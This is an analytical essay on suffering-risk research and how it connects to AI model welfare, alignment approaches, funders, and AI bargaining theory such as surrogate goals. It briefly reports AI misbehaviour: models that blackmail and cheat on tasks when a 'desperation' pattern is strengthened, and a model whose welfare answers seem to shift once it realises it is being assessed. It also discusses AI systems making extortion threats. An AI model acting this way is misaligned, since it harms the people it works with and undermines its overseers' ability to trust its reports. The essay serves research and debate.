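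Shiller and colleagues advise readers to trust the direction of the evidence and the ranking of systems more than the percentages. This advice is sound because they chose the starting figure of 1 in 6 partly to make differences between systems easy to see, and the results for language models rest on 16 expert surveys, only six of them complete. The models they assessed are also old now. *The Economist* applied the method with newer data in August 2026.

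S-risk researchers need more than this result, because a conscious system might never suffer, and a single one that does is not an s-risk. They also need to estimate how many such systems will exist and how bad their experiences will be. Rethink Priorities has also estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050.

### Model welfare at AI companies

Anthropic has done more on model welfare than any other AI company. According to Caviola and colleagues, it hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on it, asked Eleos for an outside assessment of one of its models, and gave models a way to end distressing conversations. It also discusses welfare in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The discussion took up 22 of the 123 pages in the Claude 4 card. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic brought in a clinical psychiatrist as well as Eleos, and concluded that this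 was the "most psychologically settled" model it had trained.

Anthropic's researchers also identified 171 patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation led to more blackmail and cheating on tasks, while strengthening the one for calm led to less of both. Anthropic suggests that treating models as if they had emotions may make them safer, though it does not claim that the model feels desperate. This possibility gives a company a reason to care about model welfare even if it doubts that models can suffer.

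The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with leading on model welfare but doubts its methods. He argues that the company has in effect trained its models how to answer welfare questions. Will and colleagues report that in one assessment, internal measurements suggested the model became markedly happier once it realised that the welfare team was asking. This is a serious problem because a company could train a model to stop complaining without improving its existence. People reassured by the test would then miss the kind of suffering that Tomasik and Daniel feared would be overlooked.

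Other companies have done less or taken a different view. Google DeepMind has hired people to work on digital minds, and two of its researchers have written about how a society could handle lasting disagreement over AI consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants companies to avoid building systems that merely seem conscious. Governments have also responded differently. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act mentions risks to non-human welfare, while legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI.

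Even so, Anthropic has changed how it tests and deploys its models. CLR is still hoping its work on safe Pareto improvements will lead to a similar change.

### Who pays for it

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy ran the first large funding call devoted to AI consciousness and moral status, the *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. Its partners were Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, which has since handed its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* told potential donors that promising projects worth about $2.5 million were still unfunded after the call closed.

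A second call, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026. It offered research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and Longview expected project grants to typically range from $50,000 to $2 million. A $2 million grant would fund CRS at its usual budget for 16 years.

Much of this money comes from people who also fund work on existential risk. Longview supported more than 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks in 2025. That year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $166,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn to the Rethink Priorities team that built the Digital Consciousness Model, about a fifth of the team's estimated spending. In 2026, it recommended more than $650,000 for Reciprocal Research from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. It also recommended $362,000 for CLR, up from $200,000 in 2025.

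Macroscopic Ventures connects the field to s-risk research more directly, having funded both the New York University programme and the Center on Long-Term Risk. It gave away about $30 million in 2025 and has also invested in Anthropic. The grants directory Granted AI, which is not a strong source, lists Eleos as another past grantee. If the directory is right, an investor in Anthropic has helped pay for the group that reviews Anthropic's models.

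The field is therefore less independent than it looks. It has its own name, conferences and university centres, but it relies heavily on a few donors who also support existential-risk or s-risk work. Some support comes from elsewhere. AI companies pay their own welfare staff, the company Conscium provided seed money for a new group called PRISM, and Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on research into how the brain produces experience and intelligence, though little of Astera's money may reach people who study AI welfare.

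Longview Philanthropy's selection criteria show how existential-risk concerns can shape the field. Its ideal research fellow understands how digital minds bear on existential risk from AI. Longview also warns that too much sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce risks, and it prefers open-minded research to advocacy for a particular view. It has good reasons for these preferences, since a public that wrongly believed chatbots were conscious might resist shutting down a dangerous one. But an applicant who thinks AI suffering matters more than human survival would probably word the application carefully, much as an author following EAF's guidelines would.

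### How much does the field owe to s-risk research?

Arguments about digital minds are often close to those of s-risk writers. In *Saving Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that preventing AI suffering should be a global priority. Nathan Rourke's *Mind Crime* asks whether people are heading for a moral catastrophe in which they mistreat digital minds on a vast scale.

Rethink Priorities justifies its work differently. In the introduction to their paper, Shiller and colleagues warn against both using conscious systems as mere tools and giving consideration to unconscious ones at the expense of humans and animals. The introduction does not mention s-risks or astronomical suffering. It cites philosophers such as Jonathan Birch and Eric Schwitzgebel, as well as Bostrom and Shulman, two of the existential-risk authors who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Both s-risk researchers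 and people who have never heard of their field could accept this reasoning.

The two fields have a few other visible links besides CRS's help with the 2025 London conference. In December 2024, CLR's grant fund paid £18,000 for what appears to have been work on digital minds, according to another Granted AI listing. SPAR, the mentoring programme through which CLR supervises students, also offers projects on AI welfare. These examples are too few to tell how many researchers the fields share.

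Tomasik's early paper also does not prove that today's field descends from his work. Philosophers of mind and people in the animal movement come to the question naturally, and chatbots that talk about their feelings have led everyone else to ask it. S-risk writers can claim to have seen the problem early, but it might well have attracted attention without them.

### Neglect and deliberate harm

Research on digital minds shows that a concern with suffering can gain attention in universities and companies without the s-risk label. One advantage is that it deals with products that already exist, so Anthropic can assess a model this month and change how it deploys the next one. People can also object to the mistreatment of a sentient being without expecting a bad future or putting suffering before happiness.

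This approach works best against neglect. If a company makes a million sentient assistants miserable because nobody noticed, a reliable test and a cheap change in training might solve the problem. The approach would do little against an AI system that creates suffering minds to put pressure on an opponent. EAF's research agenda suggested that such threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The aggressor creates these minds because it knows they will suffer, so a welfare assessment would not deter it, just as it would not deter a sadistic dictator. Greater concern for digital minds could even strengthen the threat, which works only on someone who cares about the victims.

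Researchers who study these dangers have no present-day victim to examine and no product to improve, so they have a harder time interesting a company's welfare team. Some of their work could still fit Longview's 2026 call, which invited research on the character of AI models and on how interactions between AI agents might affect their welfare, two subjects close to CLR's own.

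## AI alignment: where it reduces s-risks and where it may not

A company's welfare team cannot prevent threats or sadism, but AI alignment might. Alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and hardly any designer intends astronomical suffering. An aligned AI powerful enough to run the world would not try to cause such suffering and could stop anyone who did. Lukas Gloor, who researched s-risks at FRI and CLR, has sometimes heard people conclude from this that s-risk research is unnecessary. If they are right, it hardly matters whether s-risk researchers work inside the existential-risk community or apart from it, because alignment researchers are already doing that work.

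### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Gloor had studied the question earlier with Kaj Sotala, a colleague at FRI. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), they argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could either prevent astronomical suffering or cause it.

Suffering might arise if nobody were in overall control, because competition can force people to give up things they value or lose to rivals who do. In an example from Bostrom, computer copies of human brains do most of the world's work, and anxious or unhappy copies are more productive than happy ones. Firms with miserable workers would then outcompete the others, even if no owner wanted misery. Better technology would also give cruel people more victims. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of simulated opponents, and a future game might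 use opponents that can suffer.

A superintelligence could prevent all this if it had the right values and became a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Sotala and Gloor thought other routes to a singleton, such as a world government, were unlikely to succeed soon.

They described three ways a superintelligence could cause the suffering. It might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour. It might run simulations of sentient beings, to learn something or to blackmail an opponent. Or it might have values that are mostly right but contain a flaw that ruins the result. Later writers usually call this a near miss.

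Some of these outcomes could happen even if alignment succeeds. If designers care only about humans, an AI could carry out their wishes exactly while using programs that suffer as labor. Designers might tell the AI to give every living person a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some owners would use theirs for cruelty. Even an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, and so counts suffering as bad, could decide to cause a great deal of it. Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost with each second of delay in settling space. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

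*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a related tradeoff, though it is not about s-risks. A misaligned AI could take power from humanity, while dangerous people could use an aligned one to get what they want. The paper concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. The sadistic dictator whom Althaus and Baumann feared would be an extreme case of misuse, and an obedient AI would serve him better than a disobedient one.

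Sotala and Gloor's top recommendation was general alignment work, because astronomical suffering would go against most humans' values. They also wanted research on fail-safes, which limit the damage if alignment goes wrong. They thought it should be much easier to give an AI a goal that avoids terrible futures than one that captures everything people value. Designers might therefore add a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the fallback would have to take over at the right moment. A fallback goal of reducing suffering could also backfire, because a rival AI could create suffering to extort concessions.

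### Why a small error could be worse than a large one

The standard example of an AI with values far from human ones is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would probably kill everyone for their atoms, and some of its worker programs might suffer, but it would not value minds for their own sake. An AI with nearly human values would aim to fill the universe with minds, and any mistake about how they should live would affect all of them.

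Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought preventing the "improper" dreams it might cause was more important than preventing the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history and gave too much weight to such attitudes could build something resembling a utopia but full of avoidable pain.

In Reducing Suffering's *Near miss*, Tomasik warns that promoting your values more successfully can make the future worse by those values. He proposes a Laffer-type curve for alignment research, after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. Suffering would likewise increase as alignment goes from hopeless to mediocre, and decrease only as it goes from mediocre to good. People who do not put suffering first have reached a similar worry, which *Mediocre AI safety as existential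 risk* raises about existential risk in general.

These are arguments about what could happen. The Victorian example shows only that human values have included indifference to pain, not how often an AI trained on human judgements would pick up that indifference and act on it everywhere.

### Hyperexistential separation

Sotala and Gloor credit one possible safeguard to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2017 entry *Hyperexistential separation* defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants designers to keep any advanced AI so different from one that would cause such an outcome that no small error could turn it into that kind of AI.

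An AI might score every possible future and then bring about the one with the highest score. Suppose it gives utopia 100, an empty universe 0 and endless torture −1,000. If a programming mistake or a damaged memory chip reverses the signs of these scores, utopia gets −100 and torture gets 1,000, so the AI chooses torture. It can find the worst future only because its designers described that future so precisely. An extortionist could use the same information to work out the most effective threat.

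Now suppose the designers label both death and torture "bad" and score each −1. If the sign flips, the AI seeks something bad but has no reason to prefer torture. Most ways of achieving its goal would kill everyone rather than torture them, which is still a catastrophe but not a hyperexistential one.

Yudkowsky considers an easier solution and rejects it. Designers could add a decoy to the AI's values, such as an extreme dislike of paper with a certain meaningless code on it, so that an AI with reversed values would fill the universe with that paper. But an AI with the correct values would realise that nobody would ever make such paper if the AI did not dislike it so much, and would delete the dislike from its successors.

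He does not think designers can keep a similar distance from extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that would lead to extinction. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers should be able to stay well away from them.

In their wiki entry, ignoranceprior and colleagues treat all s-risks as arguably hyperexistential, though perhaps not all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. Mixed futures are again an exception, since some people would prefer them to extinction.

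Yudkowsky's principle implies that the first powerful AI systems should not try to learn human values in full, as one approach to alignment proposes, because an AI that knows everything people want can also work out what they most dread. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, said he had once believed that an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might be enough for the AI to respect people's short-term preferences and leave them informed, in control and able to correct mistakes. Such a system poses less of this risk because it needs no complete description of good and bad futures. Alignment research may therefore reduce or increase s-risks depending on the approach, so someone has to compare the approaches with s-risks in mind.

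### Why Gloor appealed to alignment researchers

After leaving CLR, Gloor argued that alignment researchers might be better placed to make this comparison than s-risk researchers. Much research starts with a known problem and looks for solutions, but Gloor and his colleagues had started by asking what would be overwhelmingly bad by their values and then looked for ways it might happen. This attracted people with strong moral motivation but no special talent for the technical work. It also invited bias, because people who look for reasons to expect a disaster usually find some.

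S-risks are also unusually hard to influence. Researchers have to predict something about the world after powerful AI has transformed it, and forecasters have no record of success that far ahead. Gloor thinks researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on agents. An agent keeps pursuing its goals in many different circumstances, so anyone who shapes the goals of the first powerful AI systems can influence later events without predicting them in detail.

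His suggestions include hyperexistential separation and training early systems to consider only the near future. He would also try to prevent AI systems from developing malevolent motives, perhaps by studying why such motives evolved in humans. He also wants to avoid powerful AI systems that have little to lose. An AI that cares only about paperclips would regard an empty universe and a human utopia as about equally worthless, so it may take reckless risks when it bargains with others.

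Work on any of these requires understanding how developers design and train AI systems. Alignment researchers have this knowledge, which s-risk researchers mostly lacked. Gloor noted that CLR had recently begun to work with language models but still saw a significant gap between the two groups. CLR's later turn to experiments has probably narrowed that gap.

Gloor urged alignment researchers who also think about how the future might unfold not to assume that the s-risk community had everything covered. He admitted that it might be too early to design good safeguards, but alignment researchers would still be the first to notice when the work became feasible.

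This argument makes s-risk researchers more dependent on alignment researchers, but Gloor does not think that s-risk reduction is just part of alignment. A researcher who is almost certain that alignment will fail can no longer hope to give AI good values, but she may still influence which bad values it ends up with. She would consider an AI that only wants paperclips much better than one that enjoys cruelty. Research on this question is therefore useful even if every attempt at alignment fails.

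Progress in alignment may also replace distant failures with near misses. Gloor found it hard to say whether an additional alignment researcher increases or decreases s-risks, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher motivated by effective altruism resigned. Near misses would then still be a danger, and perhaps fewer of the people working on alignment would worry about them.

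### When better alignment means more suffering

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that alignment can end in distant failure, near miss or success, and that a research programme changes the probability of each as shown in the table. A distant failure causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes x units, and success causes 0.5 units, because even an aligned AI may neglect some beings.

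| | Distant failure | Near miss | Success | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering if it happens | 1 | x | 0.5 | |
| Probability without the programme | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.725 + 0.05x |
| Probability with the programme | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 + 0.1x |

The programme reduces expected suffering only if a near miss is less than 2.5 times as bad as a distant failure (0.6 + 0.1x < 0.725 + 0.05x, where x is how many times as bad it is). If the two are equally bad, expected suffering falls from 0.775 to 0.7. If a near miss is ten times as bad, expected suffering rises from 1.225 to 1.6, even though the programme makes success more likely.

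If x is 10 and further progress changes the probabilities to 20 per cent for distant failure, 5 per cent for a near miss and 75 per cent for success, expected suffering falls to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 1.075, lower than before anyone started. This is the shape of Tomasik's curve. Someone who cares only about suffering would want alignment research either to be completed or not to begin, and would worry most about it stopping halfway. Not beginning is hardly an option, because companies will try to align their systems anyway.

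We know very little about x, the average suffering across all near misses. Most near misses may be harmless. An AI with slightly wrong ideas about music, for example, would not cause an s-risk. Suppose one near miss in a hundred causes 1,000 units of suffering and the others cause 0.5, the same as success. Then x is about 10.5 and the programme does harm. If only one in a thousand is that bad, x is about 1.5 and the programme helps. Nobody can currently tell whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because no such AI exists and the scenarios come from reasoning alone. The amount of suffering in distant failures is also uncertain. If an indifferent AI would create huge numbers of suffering worker programs, distant failures could be as bad as the average near miss or worse.

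Without better evidence, it is too optimistic to assume that alignment will solve the problem anyway, but this is not a good argument against alignment research. With the other numbers unchanged, the programme is harmful at x = 10 but beneficial at x = 2. It also raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, which nearly everyone has reason to want.

### A joint portfolio

Gloor thinks longtermists do not need to settle whether alignment work as a whole increases or decreases s-risks. He would have them choose a portfolio of projects that together make alignment more likely and reduce s-risks on balance. Alignment affects s-risks only indirectly, so he expects its effect, whether good or bad, to be smaller than that of the best measures aimed directly at s-risks.

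Suppose x is 10 and the community adds a project on hyperexistential separation to the research programme. The project turns half of the remaining near misses into distant failures, leaving a 35 per cent chance of distant failure, 5 per cent of a near miss and 60 per cent of success. Expected suffering is then 0.35 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.15, compared with 1.225 with no research. This gives Ada, the optimist from the earlier examples, her better chance of a good future and Boris a future with less expected suffering.

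The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* favours targeted work, including AI designs that reduce the risk of near misses, because broad interventions affect many things at once and may backfire. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks that people who disagree about which future to aim for can still agree to keep a safe distance from the worst ones. It compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some tickets are s-risks. Reducing s-risks raises the average value of a ticket, which benefits everyone who wants to play.

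Gloor gives people who do not put suffering first a further reason to contribute. He argues that parents who want many children have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably unhappy. People who want a vast and flourishing future should likewise take reasonable precautions against filling part of it with misery. This argument is less demanding than Knutsson's objection to imposing extreme suffering for a "pure" benefit, because people who want such a future can keep their goal if they are careful.

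Gloor thinks this solution is most likely to be right if the targeted measures will work when they are needed and further research into the overall effect of alignment would not be very useful. The second condition seems to conflict with his view that the relationship between different alignment approaches and s-risks is among the most important subjects for research. Both can be true, however, because learning whether alignment research as a whole is good or bad may change little if the research will continue anyway, while learning which approaches are dangerous could change what researchers do next.

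In practice, the portfolio helps Boris only if somebody funds his part of it. If funders support the alignment programme and postpone the work on separation, he is left with expected suffering of 1.6 and only a promise that the work will be done later. ignoranceprior and colleagues report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute investigated ways to prevent s-risks, but much less than CLR and CRS did. The existential-risk community has therefore shown some willingness to do this work itself, but not enough to make specialists unnecessary. It also needs people who can say publicly that a popular alignment proposal makes near misses more likely, which is easier if their salaries do not depend on the proposal's supporters.

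### Christiano's doubts about tractability

The case for s-risk work also depends on how much a researcher can achieve. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christiano thought s-risks and alignment were in roughly the same range of tractability, but saw several reasons why s-risks might be harder. Alignment researchers have a fairly clear picture of what could go wrong, while the threats that lead to s-risks seemed to him much vaguer and the possible remedies less likely to work. He did not think the small number of s-risk researchers was a strong argument for joining them, because neglect matters mainly when it leaves easy work undone.

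This objection is strongest against proposals such as preventing malevolent motives, where it is unclear what an AI developer should do in practice. Hyperexistential separation is more definite, since it rules out particular designs. Gloor answers that s-risks will become easier to work on once we know more about what the most powerful AI systems will look like. Those systems are less hypothetical than they were in 2019, so Christiano's comparison is worth revisiting, though it may still not favour s-risks.

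Christiano also gave s-risks less weight on moral and factual grounds. He thought the best possible future is probably about as good as the worst is bad, and that people are far more likely to aim for the best. One way to compare the two futures is to ask what probability of the best would make a gamble between them as good as an empty universe. If the answer is 50 per cent, the two are equally extreme. If it is 99 per cent, the worst future is 99 times as bad as the best is good, because 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. Christiano gave between a third and a half of his credence to answers close to 50 per cent and most of the rest to somewhat higher ones. He also took seriously the possibility that the worst future is vastly more bad than the best is good, which was enough for him to give s-risks some priority.

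Christiano put the chance of significant harm from s-risks at around 1 per cent, far from negligible, but called his estimate of how bad it would be unstable. He thought an AI could get human values almost exactly backwards, and that this was more likely than landing on some random set of values, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's concern. But most of his worry about s-risks was about agents that threaten to destroy what others value and then carry out the threat. When Wiblin asked how technical research should change if s-risks became a high priority, Christiano proposed studying what leads agents to carry out such threats and how to make that less likely, rather than more alignment work.

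## Conflict between AI systems: research shared with AI strategy

EAF was already working mainly on threats and conflict when Christiano made that suggestion in 2019. An AI could threaten to create suffering minds to get its way, without being cruel. It does better if the target gives in, because carrying out the threat uses up resources and gains nothing. Disaster follows when the two sides misjudge each other, so that the target thinks the threat is a bluff but the threatener has already committed to carrying it out.

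*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) calls such threats an important form of "agential" s-risk, the kind that an agent brings about on purpose. Alignment does not remove the danger, because two AI systems can serve their owners faithfully and still fight. An aligned AI may even be a more attractive target for threats, because it would make concessions to prevent suffering.

Jesse Clifton, who later became CLR's executive director, turned this worry into a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It covers AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps massively, as the bargainers become more powerful.

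### Why rational opponents fight

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so two rational opponents should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect to win. Clifton uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why they may not reach one. They may be unable to commit to the terms, each may have private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, or they may want something they cannot divide.

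Two sides can avoid fighting over an indivisible prize by letting chance decide who gets it. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 20. Their expected payoffs from war are then 40 and 20. If both trust a simulator in which the first country wins 60 per cent of the runs, they can let a single run decide who gets the territory, which raises their expected payoffs to 60 and 40. Clifton therefore concentrates on commitment and private information.

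AI systems may be able to read one another's code, predict one another's choices and build successors that cannot depart from their instructions. These abilities would make threats more credible as well as promises.

### What a concern with suffering adds

Clifton's questions about strategy and governance are the closest to existing work. He asks how many actors will control powerful AI, whether sudden jumps in ability would favour a single winner, and whether new technology will help attackers more than defenders. He acknowledges an overlap with Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute. AI strategy researchers would pursue most of these questions even if nobody worried about s-risks, but they would be less likely to take up Clifton's proposal to study ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as models of future AI conflict. Concern about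 threats also affects which futures look safe. A single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, so Clifton considers that outcome preferable at first sight, though he doubts the full analysis is so simple. The dominant actor could also be a sadistic dictator, who would then face no rivals.

Game theorists have long studied credible commitment. In a one-off encounter between rational agents, a threat should not work if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by following through, so the target can safely refuse. But people do punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players typically reject unfair splits anyway. AI systems that learn from people, or from competing with one another, might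 acquire the same habit.

AI systems might also rush to commit themselves first. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, CLR's 2026 plan for this work, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down in that case, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise.

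Commitments can also prevent conflict. Clifton describes a program, devised by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can do better by submitting something else. Such work would clearly exist without s-risk research. The concern with suffering adds suspicion of commitment itself. Clifton points out that the law typically doesn't let an extortionist publicly ask to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat, and he wonders what would happen if everyone could make such commitments.

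Economics and international relations have a large literature on peaceful bargaining, and Clifton borrows from it. In one of his proposals, an agent demands a particular split of the prize instead of all of it, and commits to carrying out a threat only if its opponent refuses that split. Conflict still breaks out if the two agents calculate a fair split differently. His other main proposal, surrogate goals, came from s-risk researchers and is meant to make the outcome less terrible when bargaining fails.

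Clifton's work on present-day AI builds on that of machine-learning researchers who train agents in games that reward cooperation but tempt players to cheat. In his sketch, two agents agree on a measure of their joint welfare, act to maximise it, and punish any departure they detect. The harshest punishment is to minimise the cheat's welfare from then on. This deters cheating in theory, but Clifton calls it extremely dangerous and suggests more forgiving punishments. People who want AI systems to cooperate would study all of this anyway, but they may focus less on how bad the punishment is when an agent mistakes an honest move for cheating. Clifton also asks whether ordinary adversarial training, which exposes a system to situations chosen to make it fail, would reveal a tendency to make destructive threats.

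AI strategy researchers are interested in human overseers for many reasons, including the risk that people trust a machine too much. Clifton wants experiments on how people bargain with AI systems and respond to their commitments. He cites an experiment in which people playing a war game fought much more often when agreements were not enforceable. S-risk research adds a distinction between threats to what an AI delegate needs for its task, such as its resources, and threats to what the person behind the delegate values most. The second kind could be much worse, so Clifton wants to find out how to steer threateners towards the first.

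Nearly every subject on the agenda therefore fits within AI strategy, economics or machine learning. For each one, the s-risk researchers also ask how much suffering follows when cooperation fails. People outside the s-risk community helped with the research. Carl Shulman and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo commented on drafts, and Clifton says participants in CLR's workshops helped shape the agenda.

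### Reasoning about agents that cannot meet

The last part of the agenda is the most speculative. Clifton retells an experiment in which the writer Douglas Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people who cannot communicate with one another. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Each person receives $38 (19 × $2) if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. One person's answer cannot affect the others' answers, but someone who thinks they all reason alike may treat her own C as evidence that they will answer C too.

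An advanced AI might apply this reasoning to agents in distant parts of the universe, or to agents it has only imagined. It could gain by cooperating with them, but Clifton notes that such reasoning might also expose it to harm. "Acausal safety" is research on preventing mistakes in such reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that in 2025 its staff summarized an internal "overseer's manual" on the subject for collaborators elsewhere. Existential-risk researchers MacAskill and Shulman also wrote a paper on the underlying decision theory with Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, both associated with CLR.

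### How a surrogate goal works

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first article on them a year later and gave them their name. The idea is to give an agent an additional, meaningless goal and make it care about threats to that goal as much as threats to what it really values. Baumann compared the new goal to a honeypot, which attracts an attacker to something harmless.

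Suppose an AI manages resources for people who want to prevent suffering. Another AI demands 10 units from it and threatens to create suffering minds if it refuses. The target gives in 90 per cent of the time. When it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 units and the threatener loses 5. The target's owners now make it care as much about preventing anyone from printing a certain meaningless number as it does about preventing the suffering, and the threatener threatens to print the number instead.

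| | Threat to create suffering | Threat to print the number |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in (90%) | Target loses 10, threatener gains 10 | Target loses 10, threatener gains 10 |
| Target refuses (10%) | Target loses 100, threatener loses 5 | Target really loses nothing, threatener loses 5 |
| Target's expected real loss | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |

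The target's real loss falls by 10 and the threatener is no worse off. The surrogate should be slightly easier to attack, so that the threatener has a reason to switch. If printing the number lowers the threatener's payoff by 4.9 instead of 5, its expected gain rises from 8.5 to 8.51.

Neither side is worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement. It is "safe" because it doesn't depend on how often the target gives in. If the target gives in with probability q, its expected loss falls from 10q + 100(1 − q) to 10q, while the threatener gets 10q − 5(1 − q) in both cases. The owners don't need to know q or agree with the threatener about what would be fair. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed the idea into a general mathematical theory of safe Pareto improvements.

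A simulated war is another example, as long as both sides bargain exactly as they would if the war were real. DiGiovanni also describes "renegotiation". Suppose one AI will demand half the influence over a powerful successor, and its rival will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can keep its demand but also commit to fighting for control without doomsday devices if the other makes the same commitment, which would reduce the losses from their conflict.

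*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts surrogate goals with a commitment never to give in to threats. Such a commitment makes the threatener worse off, so the threatener has reason to resist it, perhaps by making its own commitment first, but has no reason to resist a surrogate goal. This holds only if the threatener wants the 10 units. A sadist who wants the suffering itself would lose by accepting a harmless substitute, so surrogate goals offer little protection against the malevolent actors that Althaus and Baumann studied.

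### Conditions and objections

The example assumes that the target gives in as often as before. If the target gave in to only half of the threats against the number, the threatener would expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and would go back to threatening suffering. If the target always gave in, it would lose 10 instead of 9 and the threatener would gain 10, which rewards extortion. The aim of the 2026 paper on language models is therefore to make an agent respond the same way to both threats.

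The threatener must also believe that the target really has the surrogate goal. It may suspect that the target will ignore the threat, because the target's owners never cared about that goal. Clifton notes that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify. A target might use a cryptographic proof to reveal its surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat, but nobody has shown that this would work for a complex AI.

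The surrogate goal must not attract many extra threats either. Baumann wanted "threatener-neutrality", which in the example means that threateners gain about as much from making threats as before. Private information makes this difficult, because a threatener may know better than the target how much its own reputation would suffer, or how other parties would react, if it carried out each threat. Baumann listed this problem first among the obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and modelled it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

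A second AI might stand to lose 100 by creating suffering minds, because its allies would desert it. Threatening to create them is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to it, so it never makes the threat. With the surrogate goal in place, it can threaten to print a number instead. Its allies don't mind that, and it would lose only 5 by doing it, so it starts making threats and the target loses a further 9. The surrogate goal saved the target 10 on the first threatener, so one such newcomer reduces the net gain to 1, and two produce a net loss of 8.

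This calculation depends on the owners' values. If they regard the suffering as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the surrogate goal saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 on the first threatener, and they could tolerate 11 newcomers at a loss of 9 each. So Boris, who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness, would adopt a surrogate goal in some cases where Ada would reject it, although both would favor one in the original example.

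One objection DiGiovanni discusses is that people who expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict may bargain harder, much as insured drivers may take more risks. An AI that would otherwise have demanded 50 per cent might demand 60 because it knows that a failed negotiation will be harmless. Its opponent would then have reason to reject the whole arrangement. Researchers disagree about how to rule this out. One option is to require that an agent's demands don't depend on whether its opponent takes part. A stricter option is to require the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't take part. Oesterheld has warned that the problem could begin years earlier, if people make many other decisions differently because they expect to use surrogate goals.

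He has also identified what he calls a gap in the theory, which is that proving a surrogate goal beats the agent's default behaviour does not prove that it beats every alternative. The target in the example might prefer some third policy, such as refusing more often, and the proof gives no reason to choose the surrogate goal instead.

Agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which gives them a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution based on renegotiation. Under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. A target that would lose 10 by conceding could then be sure of not losing 100. The paper also proves that renegotiation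 cannot provide any better guarantee.

Their result assumes that players make commitments independently and can verify how an opponent would have acted in other circumstances. DiGiovanni now thinks that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it encourages opponents to exploit it. The theory is therefore far from ready for an AI company to use, though the objections have made its conditions much more precise than they were in 2017.

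### From s-risk research to cooperative AI

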